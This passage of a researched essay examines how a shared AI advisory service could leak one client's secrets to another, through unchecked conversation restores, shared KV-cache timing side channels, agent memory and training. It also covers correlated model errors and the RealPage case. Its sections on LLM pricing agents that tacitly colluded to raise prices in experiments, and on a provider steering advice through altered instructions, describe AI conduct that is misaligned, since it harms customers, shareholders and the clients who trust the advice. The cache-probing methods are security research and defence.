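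Rushby gives a sound mathematical basis for one weaker condition, which lets information pass from Alder to Birch only through a trusted component called a *downgrader*. This might be a program that publishes how many questions the service answered each day. An auditor then knows which component to inspect, but Rushby treats what that component may release as a separate problem.

Li and Zdancewic address that problem with *relaxed noninterference*, in which the owner of a secret specifies the calculations whose results may become public. For a password, the owner might let the system compare it with what a user types and reveal only whether they match. Alder might similarly let Cedar's board learn whether Alder's ceiling was above the lowest price the board would accept. But if the board could change that price and ask again, it could work out the ceiling to within £1 million from ten answers,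 so Alder would also have to limit the number of questions.

Li and Zdancewic also discuss *robust declassification*, which requires the decision to release something to depend only on trustworthy data. Under this condition, Birch could not trigger a release by wording its question cleverly. A survey of the field, *Declassification* (2009), sorts such conditions by what a system releases, who releases it, where in the system the release happens and when. Alder's contract could settle all four by stating that only Alder may authorise the comparison, that only one named program may carry it out, and that the board will get a single yes or no after bidding closes.

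Other conditions limit the amount of leakage, either in bits or through *differential privacy*, which mathematically limits how much one client's data can change what a system releases. Li and Zdancewic object that comparing quantities of leaked information often has no directly sensible meaning. For example, a ten-bit limit might protect a long business plan well but still allow a disastrous leak of a bidding ceiling.

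All these exceptions make a service harder to audit one part at a time. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, by Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, notes that strict noninterference is *compositional*, meaning parts that satisfy it separately also satisfy it together, and that permitting releases removes this guarantee. Suppose one feature of the service reveals that Alder's ceiling is above £835 million, and another reveals that it is below £845 million. Either fact alone leaves Birch with a range of hundreds of millions of pounds, but together they narrow it to £10 million. An auditor who approved each feature separately would miss this.

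## How can one client's information reach another inside an AI service?

Several ordinary features of an AI service could carry Alder's ceiling to Birch. The service may save conversations, reuse recent calculations, search files, keep notes for its agents and train new models on what clients type. The provider's staff may also be able to read the text. These routes differ greatly in how much they reveal. A saved conversation can reveal everything Alder wrote, while a cache of recent calculations usually only lets someone confirm a guess.

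### Stored conversations

When a client returns to an old conversation, the service has to reload either its text or its *KV cache*, the intermediate numbers the model computed when it first processed the text. With the cache, the model can continue the conversation without processing the text again.

Reloading a saved conversation is safe only if the service checks whose it is. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, found that llama.cpp did not make this check. Llama.cpp is free software for running language models on one's own computers, and several people can share one copy. The researchers switched on its option for saving conversations and created two clients, each with its own valid key. The first client put a random code into a conversation and saved it, and the second asked the program to restore that conversation. The program checked that the second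 client's key was valid but not that the conversation belonged to that client, and it restored the conversation in all 200 trials.

The researchers then had each model continue the restored conversation, and the secret code was repeated in 126 of the 200 trials. Two of the four models repeated it every time, one did so half the time, and one did so only once in 50 trials. Even when a model did not repeat the code, the second client had already gained access to the first client's saved work.

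Virtu's shared logins created much the same weakness. A service can fix it by recording who owns each saved conversation and refusing access to everyone else. That check should add very little overhead, but programmers have to add it to every feature that can reopen a conversation. The researchers tested their own copies of llama.cpp. A commercial provider's account system may well make this check already, but Alder can't tell from outside.

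A provider can also delete conversations after use, so that a faulty check has less to expose, but complete deletion is difficult. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to destroy each document and conversation when a session ends. In 72 of the team's own tests, which checked for leftovers on the user's device and the server, among other places, the system succeeded 76.75 per cent of the time on average. Deletion also prevents Alder from returning to its earlier work or showing an auditor what the advisor told it.

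### What a shared cache gives away

A service can also reuse the KV cache from one conversation in another. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a product's standing instructions, so the model can skip the part it has already processed. The two texts must match exactly from the first word, and some services require a match of at least 1,024 *tokens* (words or pieces of words).

A reply starts sooner when the server has already processed the opening text. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, a model started to answer after 20 milliseconds when the server had done so, and after 786 milliseconds when it had not. The researchers could tell the two cases apart just as reliably over the internet. Some services report how many tokens came from the cache, so no timing is needed.

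If clients share a cache, Birch can use it to check a guess. Suppose someone sends Birch what looks like a leaked draft of Alder's offer letter. Birch submits the draft to the advisor, and an unusually quick reply suggests that another client has recently submitted the same text, so the draft is probably real. Birch doesn't learn which client submitted it, and it learns nothing if its copy differs from the original near the start. Birch also has to submit the draft before the cached text expires, which providers say happens after between about five minutes and 24 hours.

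Repeated guesses can reveal more. If Birch knew the letter up to the price, it might test one price after another. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) recovered eight successive words this way, picking each from four candidates, after planting the words on a live service themselves. The eight words held 16 bits of information, and ten bits would be enough to find Alder's ceiling to the nearest million. But the researchers already knew the preceding text and the four candidates for each word. The method also depends on how finely the service reports reuse and on the text staying in the cache throughout.

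### Audits of commercial services

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. To check for sharing between customers, they used two accounts. The first sent a text of 5,000 random letters, and the second sent the same text with the last 5 per cent changed. The researchers compared response times for the second account's text with those for entirely new random text, taking 250 measurements of each, and reported a cache only if the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

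Eight of the providers reused text, seven of them across all their customers. OpenAI reused text across customers in a model that converts text into numbers for search, but its chat model GPT-4o mini reused text only within one organisation. The researchers told the providers what they had found, and at least five made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations.

*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that commercial services now generally keep a separate cache for each organisation, workspace or account. This separation protects Alder only if the company running the model can tell Alder and Birch apart. Some customers reach a model through a *relay*, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Each customer has its own account with the relay, but the relay may send everyone's requests through a single account with the company running the model.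 That company then treats Alder and Birch as one customer, and they share a cache.

Sun and colleagues set up five open-source relay programs and connected them to OpenAI and Anthropic. By default, none of the programs gave each customer a separate account with the model's maker. When two customers shared an account, the second could detect that the first had sent a particular text. This was true of every program, with both companies' models.

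The team also tested OpenRouter, a commercial relay that reports 10 million users. Before seeing any results, the team chose 28 heavily used models. It found reuse between customers' accounts for 12 of them. One model showed none on the route tested, 11 gave inconclusive results, and the team did not test the other four. On one route, the team detected the other customer's text in all five trials that used OpenRouter's own account, and in none of the five that used separate accounts the customers supplied.

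A specialised advisor that runs on another company's model could have the same fault. It might keep its clients' files separate but still merge them in the model maker's cache if it sends every request through one account. Sun and colleagues did not test legal or financial products, and Alder cannot easily find out which account its requests go through.

An intermediary could close this route by giving each client a separate cache at the model's maker, but it may not be able to get enough of them. Anthropic allows an organisation at most 100 workspaces, each with its own cache, and OpenAI separates caches only by organisation. The intermediary could instead attach a label derived from the client's identity to each request, so that only requests with the same label can share cached text. In trials with one provider, different labels prevented reuse in all five attempts, although the provider's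 documentation did not promise this. After replaying 5,713 requests, the team estimated that labels would raise costs by 1.7 to 2.5 per cent, provided clients still shared the public instructions at the start of each request.

Labels can also get lost inside a single service. Large services run on many servers, and some keep cached work in a pool that every server can use. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined software in which each server kept differently labelled requests apart, but the pool identified cached work only by the text and a few details of the model. By timing replies from a second server, the researchers could pick out a victim's text from 100 candidates 93 per cent of the time, and from ten or fewer every time.

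Song and colleagues then added the missing labels to the pool. This ended the unsafe reuse and changed response times by no more than 0.34 milliseconds. It takes more storage, because the pool has to keep a separate copy of the same work for each label. The researchers also tested two releases of one program and found that only the newer already kept labelled requests apart, so an auditor's finding may hold for only one version of the software.

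### Why a service cannot hide the savings

Separate caches slow the service more when clients send much of the same text. Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, compared a separate cache for each user with one shared cache. Separate caches lengthened the wait for the start of an answer by 2.3 to 8.9 per cent for a model with 13 billion weights, and by 8.3 to 38.9 per cent for one with 70 billion. The paper proposes software that checks text for sensitive details, such as identity numbers and bank records, and shares only text it classifies as safe. The protection therefore depends on correct classification, and a filter built to find personal details could easily miss a bidding limit.

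Sun and Xiao explain why delaying quick replies until they look like slow ones doesn't make a shared cache safe. Requests wait in a queue, and when the model skips work on cached text, every request further back finishes sooner. Birch could therefore ignore the delayed reply and time its own later requests. In one test, a cached text of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner.

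Sun and Xiao scored their attack as the chance that it reported "cached" for text in the cache minus the chance that it did so for text not in the cache. A perfect attack scores 1, and random guessing scores 0. On a server handling recorded real traffic at up to half its capacity, a single attempt scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Random delays could reduce the score to 0.1, but only if they averaged 9 to 16 times the time the cache saved. Clients would then wait longer than if the service had no cache.

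The two researchers also proved a limit that no disguise can escape. If Birch benefits from text that Alder sent, the benefit itself is evidence that someone sent it. Suppose the service holds any attacker's score to at most *a*, and *k* other clients have sent a particular text. Sharing that text can then improve Birch's service, on average, by at most

R × k × a

where R is the gap between the best and worst service Birch could receive. For example, suppose that no request takes more than ten seconds, five other clients have sent the text, and the highest permitted score is 0.01. Sharing can shorten Birch's average wait by at most half a second (10 × 5 × 0.01).

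If the permitted score is zero, which amounts to noninterference for the cache, Birch gains nothing. The provider could still skip the repeated work and save energy, but it would have to delay each reply until the full work would have finished. The proof covers clients within ordinary usage limits, and the experiments ran on the researchers' own servers. Sun and Xiao advise providers to keep a separate cache for each group of people who trust one another, and to treat any wider sharing as a decision to accept a leak.

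Sharing only public documents does not solve the problem, because a client's interest in a document may be secret. Sun and Xiao built a system that answered questions by retrieving passages from 48 Wikipedia articles. An attacker who knew when the victim would ask a question could identify which of four candidate passages the system had retrieved 85 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on how busy the server was. Birch might similarly discover that someone was studying the pension liabilities in Cedar's published accounts.

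The most thorough remedy is to give each client its own copy of the model on its own computers, so that clients share no cache. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the equipment for one copy of a large model costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $100,000 per copy, equipment for 3,000 clients would cost $300 million. Separate copies may still share other equipment. The team's own design gives each department of an organisation its own copy, and in 55 attacks on it the defences held 92 per cent of the time. The remaining weaknesses included badly configured credentials and shared logging systems.

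### Agents that search and remember

An information barrier designed for people mostly controls who may open which files. Pereyra of Harvey argues that such barriers work poorly when software reads the files. By Pereyra's estimate, a junior lawyer reviews 30 to 50 documents a day, few enough for a supervisor to notice one from the wrong client. An AI agent can process hundreds in minutes, and the supervisor sees only the finished work.

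An agent's searches add to the risk because retrieval software often looks for passages close in meaning to the question, and a rival's files may be the closest match. If one law firm has acted for both Alder and Birch, and a single index covers all its files, the best match for Birch's question about Cedar's value could be Alder's valuation of Cedar. The software therefore has to exclude Alder's files before it searches. Telling the model to ignore them afterwards is too late, because they are already in its context.

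An agent's memory can also carry one client's information into later jobs. After finishing Alder's work, an agent might save a note such as "lenders stop at twelve times profit for companies like Cedar". The note names no client and reads like general experience, but it came from Alder's private talks with its bank. Human advisers also struggle to separate experience from secrets, but software can copy the note word for word into every later job.

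Pereyra proposes confining each agent to one *matter*, a law firm's term for one piece of work for one client. Whatever the agent reads, writes or remembers stays within that matter, even if the lawyer using it is allowed to open others. This is stricter than separating clients. If the firm advises Elm Bank on its loans to both bidders, an agent confined to one client could read the papers for both loans, but an agent confined to one matter could not. Pereyra also wants agents to take their limits from the firm's existing document and conflict-checking systems, so nobody has to maintain a second set of barriers.

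When the limits are unclear, Pereyra wants the software to *fail closed*, meaning that it skips the document and reports the skip. He says document systems often do the opposite, opening the file and logging the access for later review. He acknowledges that skipping documents can make the agent's work less complete. Confinement also stops the agent from reusing a good contract clause that the firm wrote for someone else, even though clients pay a firm partly for such experience. And it cannot detect papers filed under the wrong matter.

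Pereyra is describing a product his company sells, and he gives no figures for how often it fails. Other research supports his concern. In the trials by Baig and colleagues, agents often asked for data outside their proper scope. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists faulty permissions in document search, reuse of old context and shared pools of memory among the threats operators should monitor, but it is a position paper and does not measure how common these faults are. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) adds that tools with broader permissions than an agent's task requires can bring private data into the agent's context or the system's logs.

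### What a model learns from its clients

Because clients share a model's weights, anything the weights contain is potentially available to every client. During training, software adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in its training text. Most of what the model learns this way is general, such as grammar or the usual structure of a contract. But it may also be able to reproduce particular passages, which researchers call *memorisation*. Someone who supplies the beginning of a memorised passage may get the rest from the model.

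Research on extracting such passages dates to at least 2021, when Carlini and colleagues published a paper that Ibrahim and colleagues cite. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in the training data. Alder's ceiling would therefore be at greater risk if its staff had pasted a memo containing it into 200 conversations than if they had mentioned it in a single question.

Training is a slow way for a secret to pass from one client to another. The provider has to collect the conversations, train on them and release the new model, and by then the auction for Cedar may be over. Birch would also have trouble telling a memorised figure from one the model had made up. The risk is more serious for secrets that stay valuable for years, such as a manufacturing process or the weak point in a long lawsuit.

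A provider can prevent this by not training on clients' conversations, as OpenAI promises its business customers by default, though it then loses material that might improve its models. According to Zhang and colleagues' *Burn-After-Use*, DeepSeek and Mistral have also said that they do not keep data for long-term training if it comes through the programming interfaces that businesses use to build products. Public chat services, by contrast, typically keep conversations to improve their models, as Anthropic's policy allowed in the Heppner case. If one of Alder's directors asked about the bid from a personal account, the company's business contract would not protect that conversation.

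Some clients want a model trained on their own documents. A provider can do this with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights used only for that client's requests. Separate adapters are not enough if the clients share a cache. Song and colleagues trained two adapters to give opposite verdicts on whether a review was favourable, then let requests using one adapter reuse cached work from the other. Accuracy fell from 94 to 64 per cent, and some requests returned the answer that the other adapter would have given. This happened without any attack, and an auditor who examined the adapters and the cache separately might have approved both.

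### Limiting what training can reveal

A provider that does train on clients' conversations can use *differential privacy* to limit how much the result depends on any one record. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in a single record, and let M be a training method that involves some randomness. M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

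Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Pr stands for probability, and e is about 2.718. If ε is 0, every result is equally likely whichever version of the record the provider used, so no one can learn anything about the record from the model. Larger values of ε let the record influence the result more. In practice, the training software caps how far each record can move the weights and then adds random noise.

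Suppose Birch knows that Alder's ceiling is either £840 million or £860 million and thinks the two equally likely. The ceiling appears in one record, and the provider has trained its model with ε = 1. Any output Birch gets from the model can be at most 2.718 times as likely under one figure as under the other. Birch's odds on the right figure can therefore rise from even to at most 2.718 to 1, and its confidence from 50 per cent to at most 73 per cent (2.718 ÷ 3.718), however many questions it asks.

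The guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If each conversation is a record, a client with many conversations has much weaker protection, because the values of ε add up. With ε = 0.1 for each conversation, a client with 500 conversations has a guarantee of only ε = 50 for all its data. The limit on the odds is then e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹ to 1, which is too high to give any practical protection, though the model may still not have learned the client's secret.

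To bring that client's overall guarantee back to ε = 1, the provider would need ε = 0.002 for each conversation, or it could treat all of a client's conversations as one record and cap their combined influence. Either way, it has to add more noise or learn less from each client, so the training data becomes less useful.

Even a guarantee for each client can be too weak if several clients know the same secret. Alder, its bank and its law firm might all discuss the ceiling with the advisor from separate accounts. A guarantee of ε = 1 for each becomes ε = 3 for all three, and a guess with a 50 per cent chance of being right could then rise to 95 per cent.

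### The provider's own people

Someone at the provider can also learn Alder's secret without the model repeating it, because clients' text often remains in places that were never meant to store it. Ibrahim and colleagues searched the working memory of one copy of llama.cpp after 12 clients had used it in turn, and recovered text from 11 of them. They modified the program to erase more, which reduced the recoverable text by 69 per cent, but they could still recover some from 11 of the 12 clients.

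They also found that LM Studio, another program for running models locally, wrote users' questions into a plain-text log by default. The questions were still readable days later, and changing one setting stopped the logging. Both programs run models on users' own machines, but a commercial service also has working memory and logs, and its engineers may be able to read them.

A provider can restrict this access to a few approved people and log each use, as Anthropic says it does for the business conversations it retains. The provider might also run the model in a *secure enclave*, a protected area of a processor designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading its contents. Such measures make faults harder to diagnose, because an engineer investigating a bad answer often needs to see the question.

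Research staff may also want to read conversations to find out where the advisor makes mistakes or what clients use it for. A promise not to train on clients' data doesn't cover this, because a person can read a conversation without adding it to a training set. Alder would need a separate promise about who may read its conversations and for what purpose.

The temptation to misuse clients' information is greatest if the provider or its owner also invests. Merrill Lynch did, and its own traders copied clients' orders. An AI provider's traders might not even need to read a conversation. Suppose its product team keeps a chart of the companies that clients ask about. If questions about Cedar rose from five a week to 300, mostly from investment banks and law firms, a trader who saw the chart could guess that a bid was coming, just as a bank's trader might after seeing Cedar on the restricted list.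 The provider could keep the chart from its investment staff, or delay it until any bid was likely to be public. It could also add noise under differential privacy, but enough noise to hide Alder's bid might make the chart much less useful to the product team.

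## How can one advisor influence many clients together without passing on a secret?

Alder and Birch take advice from the same source, so a provider could close every route described so far and still move both in the same direction. Even a perfect information barrier doesn't prevent this, because no information has to pass between the clients.

The barrier also makes the influence harder to notice. Suppose honest valuations typically miss a company's eventual sale price by 20 per cent, some too high and some too low, and the advisor adds 5 per cent to every valuation. Alder could not detect the extra 5 per cent in the one valuation it receives. But the average of 400 honest valuations with independent errors should be only about 1 per cent out (20 ÷ √400), so anyone who averaged all 400 would notice an excess of 5 per cent. Rivals have good reason not to pool their valuations, and the provider,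 which alone holds all 400, may have added the 5 per cent itself.

### One model's habits

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose Elm Bank lends to 100 companies, each buying a different business and using the same AI advisor to value it. Each valuation has an error with a standard deviation, or typical size, of £40 million. Elm Bank can absorb such errors if some borrowers overpay while others underpay, but it is in trouble if they all overpay.

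How much the errors cancel depends on their *correlation*, written ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Let n be the number of clients and σ² the variance of each client's error (the square of its standard deviation). The variance of the sum of the errors is made up of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

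σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

With 100 clients and independent errors, this is 0.01σ², so the average error is typically about £4 million. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 0.31σ², and the average error is typically about £22 million. The 100 borrowers then protect Elm Bank about as well as three independent ones would. Finding more borrowers barely helps, because only the first term in the brackets shrinks as n grows. A constant bias is worse still, because if the advisor always values companies 5 per cent too high, the average is 5 per cent too high with any number of clients.

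The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, but language models do tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random guessing would produce a match a third of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models, the match rate was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent for guessing.

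Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company, but also when they were more accurate, even if different companies had built them. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Alder and Birch might therefore share errors even if they chose advisors built on different models.

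These were exam questions, and the match rate is not the ρ in the formula. Clients of a single advisor use the same model, which should make their errors more alike, but their different documents and questions should have the opposite effect. Kim and colleagues also found that a model grading other models' answers overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted mistakes it shared with them. An auditor who used a second model to check the advisor's valuations could miss errors that both models make for the same reason.

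Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 analysis, which formalised the idea. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each person who uses it and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because its failures are correlated. Each client acts sensibly by picking the most accurate advisor and has little reason to accept worse advice for the sake of variety.

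A provider could supply some variety itself. *Monoculture Robust Learning* also cites research showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models give conflicting predictions about particular people. A provider with several such models could divide its clients among them without making the advice less accurate on average. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this may be difficult with the best language models. Clients might also object, because Alder could lose Cedar just because the provider had assigned Alder the more cautious model.

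### Competitors with a common intermediary

Competition law generally prohibits agreements between competitors, not similar behaviour. Two petrol stations may read each other's signs and charge the same price. In a *hub-and-spoke conspiracy*, competitors reach an agreement through an intermediary rather than directly. The intermediary is the hub, and its arrangements with each competitor are the spokes. The hardest part to prove is usually the *rim*, an understanding among the competitors themselves. If ten landlords hire the same consultant and don't care what the others do, there are only spokes. There is also a rim if each agrees to raise rents because the consultant promises that the other nine will too.

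RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case the following January. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), landlords supplied private data about applications, signed leases, renewals and occupancy, and the software used it to recommend rents to competing landlords.

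The government also alleged that the software's design aligned rents. For example, RealPage calculated a floor and a ceiling for each property's rent from competing properties' data. The software could recommend a rent above the ceiling but not below the floor. Landlords also discussed pricing strategies at meetings of the software's users.

The government's case relied heavily on the spokes, the separate agreements it alleged each landlord had made with RealPage to share data and use the software as designed. It also alleged that RealPage and the landlords knew the software would align prices, and that the agreements together harmed competition. If courts accept this reasoning, a government may be able to act against a hub without proving that its customers made any agreement with each other.

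RealPage agreed to settle with the federal government in November 2025. It would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing, Newsday reported, and a judge still had to approve the deal. Some terms resemble an information barrier. With narrow exceptions, the software may use only public information and the property owner's own private data to recommend a rent. RealPage may train its models on other landlords' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from current leases. Its existing models must not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on such data must not distinguish areas within the country.

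Other terms address ways that landlords' prices could align without anyone's secrets being used. Each landlord must choose the percentage by which the software can go above the ceiling, and the software must be able to go below the floor by the same percentage. Suppose the floor is $1,800 and the ceiling $2,200. A landlord who lets the software go 5 per cent above the ceiling, to $2,310, must also let it go 5 per cent below the floor, to $1,710. RealPage may not require or reward acceptance of its recommendations. If a feature accepts them automatically, each landlord must be able to set it up separately.

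One term of the RealPage settlement goes further than any information barrier by restricting a shared input that contains no secrets. When a building has too little rental history, RealPage may fill the gap with a *synthetic curve*, an estimate of supply or demand made without private data. The settlement forbids competing properties with different owners to use the same curve. An AI advisor's weights are a much larger shared input, and a similar rule for them would stop a provider from serving competitors with one model.

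The settlement also requires an outside monitor to examine RealPage's compliance for three years, a period the government can extend by up to 18 months. The government may inspect the software's code and ask for documents that explain how RealPage trains it and how it sets prices. An auditor with such powers could look for built-in bias and improper access to data. The terms last seven years, though the government can end them after four.

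In July 2026 the government proposed a settlement with one of the property managers, Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains that Willow Bridge's own pricing software may not pool private data from different owners, even if they are all its clients. The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) also bars Willow Bridge from agreeing with a rival manager, "expressly or tacitly", to use a particular pricing product. Willow Bridge may still independently choose the same product as a rival.

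None of this established whether the software raised rents. Renters brought their own lawsuits, and *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing. RealPage says its data has historically pushed rents lower, as *RealPage settles antitrust lawsuit with DOJ* (The Real Deal, 2025) reports. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the government defended its own deal with RealPage in court against a group that favours stronger enforcement. Several states have told the same court that this deal does not end their own claims.

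### When language models set the prices

Language models can keep prices high even without a common pool of data. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two AI agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4, manage competing firms for 300 rounds. In each round both agents set a price, then learned their rival's price and their own sales and profit. They could not communicate in any other way. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit and never suggested cooperation. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. A later version of the paper reports that the results also hold with GPT-5.2.

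Small changes in the instructions had large effects. One version told the agent not to take actions that "undermine profitability". Another reminded it that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to total profits close to those of a monopolist owning both firms.

To find out why, the researchers reran the game from earlier rounds, replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. A provider could influence prices across a whole market in a similar way by adding what sounds like ordinary business advice to its standing instructions.

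In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested whether using different models would be a remedy. The test used a market of four firms and inexpensive models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Lee ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each, for 200 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that would maximise the firms' joint profit was 2.05. When Anthropic's Claude ran all four firms, they gained 79 per cent of the extra profit available from acting as a monopoly. The figure was 72 per cent for Google's Gemini and 24 per cent for DeepSeek. With OpenAI's GPT, the firms gained none of it because their prices drifted above the monopoly level.

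Mixing the models did not by itself reduce collusion. Gemini opened with the highest prices. Mixed markets that included it were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, while those that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one firm per model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

Gemini also gained less from the high prices than Claude or DeepSeek, because its rivals charged a few cents less and took its customers. An investigator who looked only for the firm that profited most could therefore miss the one that led prices up.

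The evidence is mixed on whether a provider can stop its models from colluding by telling them not to. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents normally raised prices when told to value future profits, but set them 29 per cent below the study's benchmark when also told to avoid collusion. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which prohibiting collusion in the instructions did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

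All these markets are simulations, and real customers and competitors are less predictable. But Lee also cites a study of German petrol stations that found higher profit margins after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

The agents in these experiments met the same rivals repeatedly, so they could respond to a price cut in the next round. Alder and Birch are bidding for Cedar only once. The danger is greater for clients that compete regularly, such as landlords in one city or private equity firms that often bid against each other. Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour in auctions, where collusion means lower bids. In an auction like Cedar's, the shareholders would be paid less.

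### Steering on purpose

A provider could steer its clients through the advisor's standing instructions, and an incident in May 2025 showed how quickly a change to such instructions can take effect. For a few hours, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about other things. One of those users, a baseball podcast, had asked for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025).

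xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever did so had got around the company's review process, xAI explained in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company promised more checks and published the instructions online. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

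According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" in July, and xAI removed another directive from its instructions. Stricter review can stop a rogue employee, but not a directive the company's managers have approved.

People noticed the change in May because Grok's replies were public and had nothing to do with the questions. Advice to Alder to bid 5 per cent more would be private and relevant, so an auditor would need some way to test for such a change. Publishing the instructions would help only if outsiders could confirm that the service was using them.

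The harm also depends on whether clients follow the advice. A client that lets an agent set its prices may be affected at once, as in Fish and colleagues' experiment, but directors who read a valuation can question it or ask their bank for another. Forecasting websites offer one way to measure how far people adopt an AI's mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) studies the limits of this influence by testing whether errors shared by AI models pass into human forecasts on Metaculus, where people estimate the probability of events whose outcomes later become known. Such a test is harder to run on confidential business advice because there is seldom a record of what the client would have decided without it.

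### Advisers who tell shareholders how to vote

The closest human precedent is probably the *proxy adviser*, a firm that recommends to investment funds how to vote at companies' shareholder meetings. A fund with shares in thousands of companies cannot study every vote, so it buys research and recommendations. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, control more than 90 per cent of this market, according to a presidential order described in Mayer Brown's *Executive order targets proxy advisors and related DEI ESG policies*. If both recommend voting against a director, many funds may do so without discussing it with each other.

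Market share shows how many investors receive the advice but not how many votes it changes. Funds may choose an adviser they already agree with, or independently reach the same conclusion from the same facts. *Executive Order Targeting ISS and Glass Lewis*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes falling support for environmental and social proposals among both investors and proxy advisers. The advisers might have led the investors or followed them, or both might have been reacting to the same political pressure.

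A researcher could learn more from an adviser that applied a strict cut-off. Suppose it opposed every executive pay plan worth more than $10 million. Plans worth $9.9 million and $10.1 million are almost the same, so if support fell sharply between them, the recommendation was probably the reason.

The dispute over these firms is about both their power and what they advise. In the order he signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump accused them of promoting "radical politically-motivated agendas" when investors' returns should be the only priority. According to JD Supra's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Focused on Proxy Advisors*, the order directed the SEC's chairman to enforce the rules against fraud if a recommendation contained material misstatements or omissions. It also directed the SEC to determine whether proxy advisers should have to register as investment advisers.

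The order did not immediately change the rules, according to NCPERS's *The White House Executive Order on Proxy Advisors*, but it did direct two other agencies to investigate the firms. The Wall Street Journal had reported a month earlier that both advisers faced antitrust investigations. A new Texas law requires proxy advisers to make extensive disclosures when they base recommendations on factors the law treats as non-financial. The advisers have challenged it in court, according to Gibson Dunn's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Addressing Proxy Advisors and Shareholder Proposals*.

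Regulating the content of advice has its own risk, because a government that can tell a dominant advisor what to recommend can move thousands of votes in the direction it prefers. A government with that power over a widely used AI advisor could do the same.

In response, Glass Lewis plans to drop its standard voting guidelines in 2027 and help each client develop its own. It also said it would register with the SEC as an investment adviser, as ISS had already done, according to Skadden's *White House Executive Order Aims To Restrict the Influence of Proxy Advisory* (2025). ISS now assesses some kinds of shareholder proposal, including those on diversity, case by case instead of generally supporting them.

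Separate guidelines should make clients' votes less alike if the clients want different things. They would not help if Glass Lewis misread a company's accounts and sent the same analysis to every client. An AI provider could likewise let Alder and Birch choose their own assumptions about interest rates and risk, but the same model would still interpret Cedar's accounts for both.

### When clients ought to agree

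Good advice to different clients is also correlated. If Alder and Birch ask how much tax they would owe on the same transaction, they should get the same answer. An auditor who treated every agreement as suspicious would penalise correct advice.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms ranked applicants independently and at random, only about 0.3 per cent would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a language model picked at random, the figure was around 20 per cent. But if all 20 firms ranked the applicants perfectly, they would all interview the same quarter, and 75 per cent would get no interview. We therefore cannot tell from the share of people whom every firm rejects whether the firms share a prejudice or good judgement.

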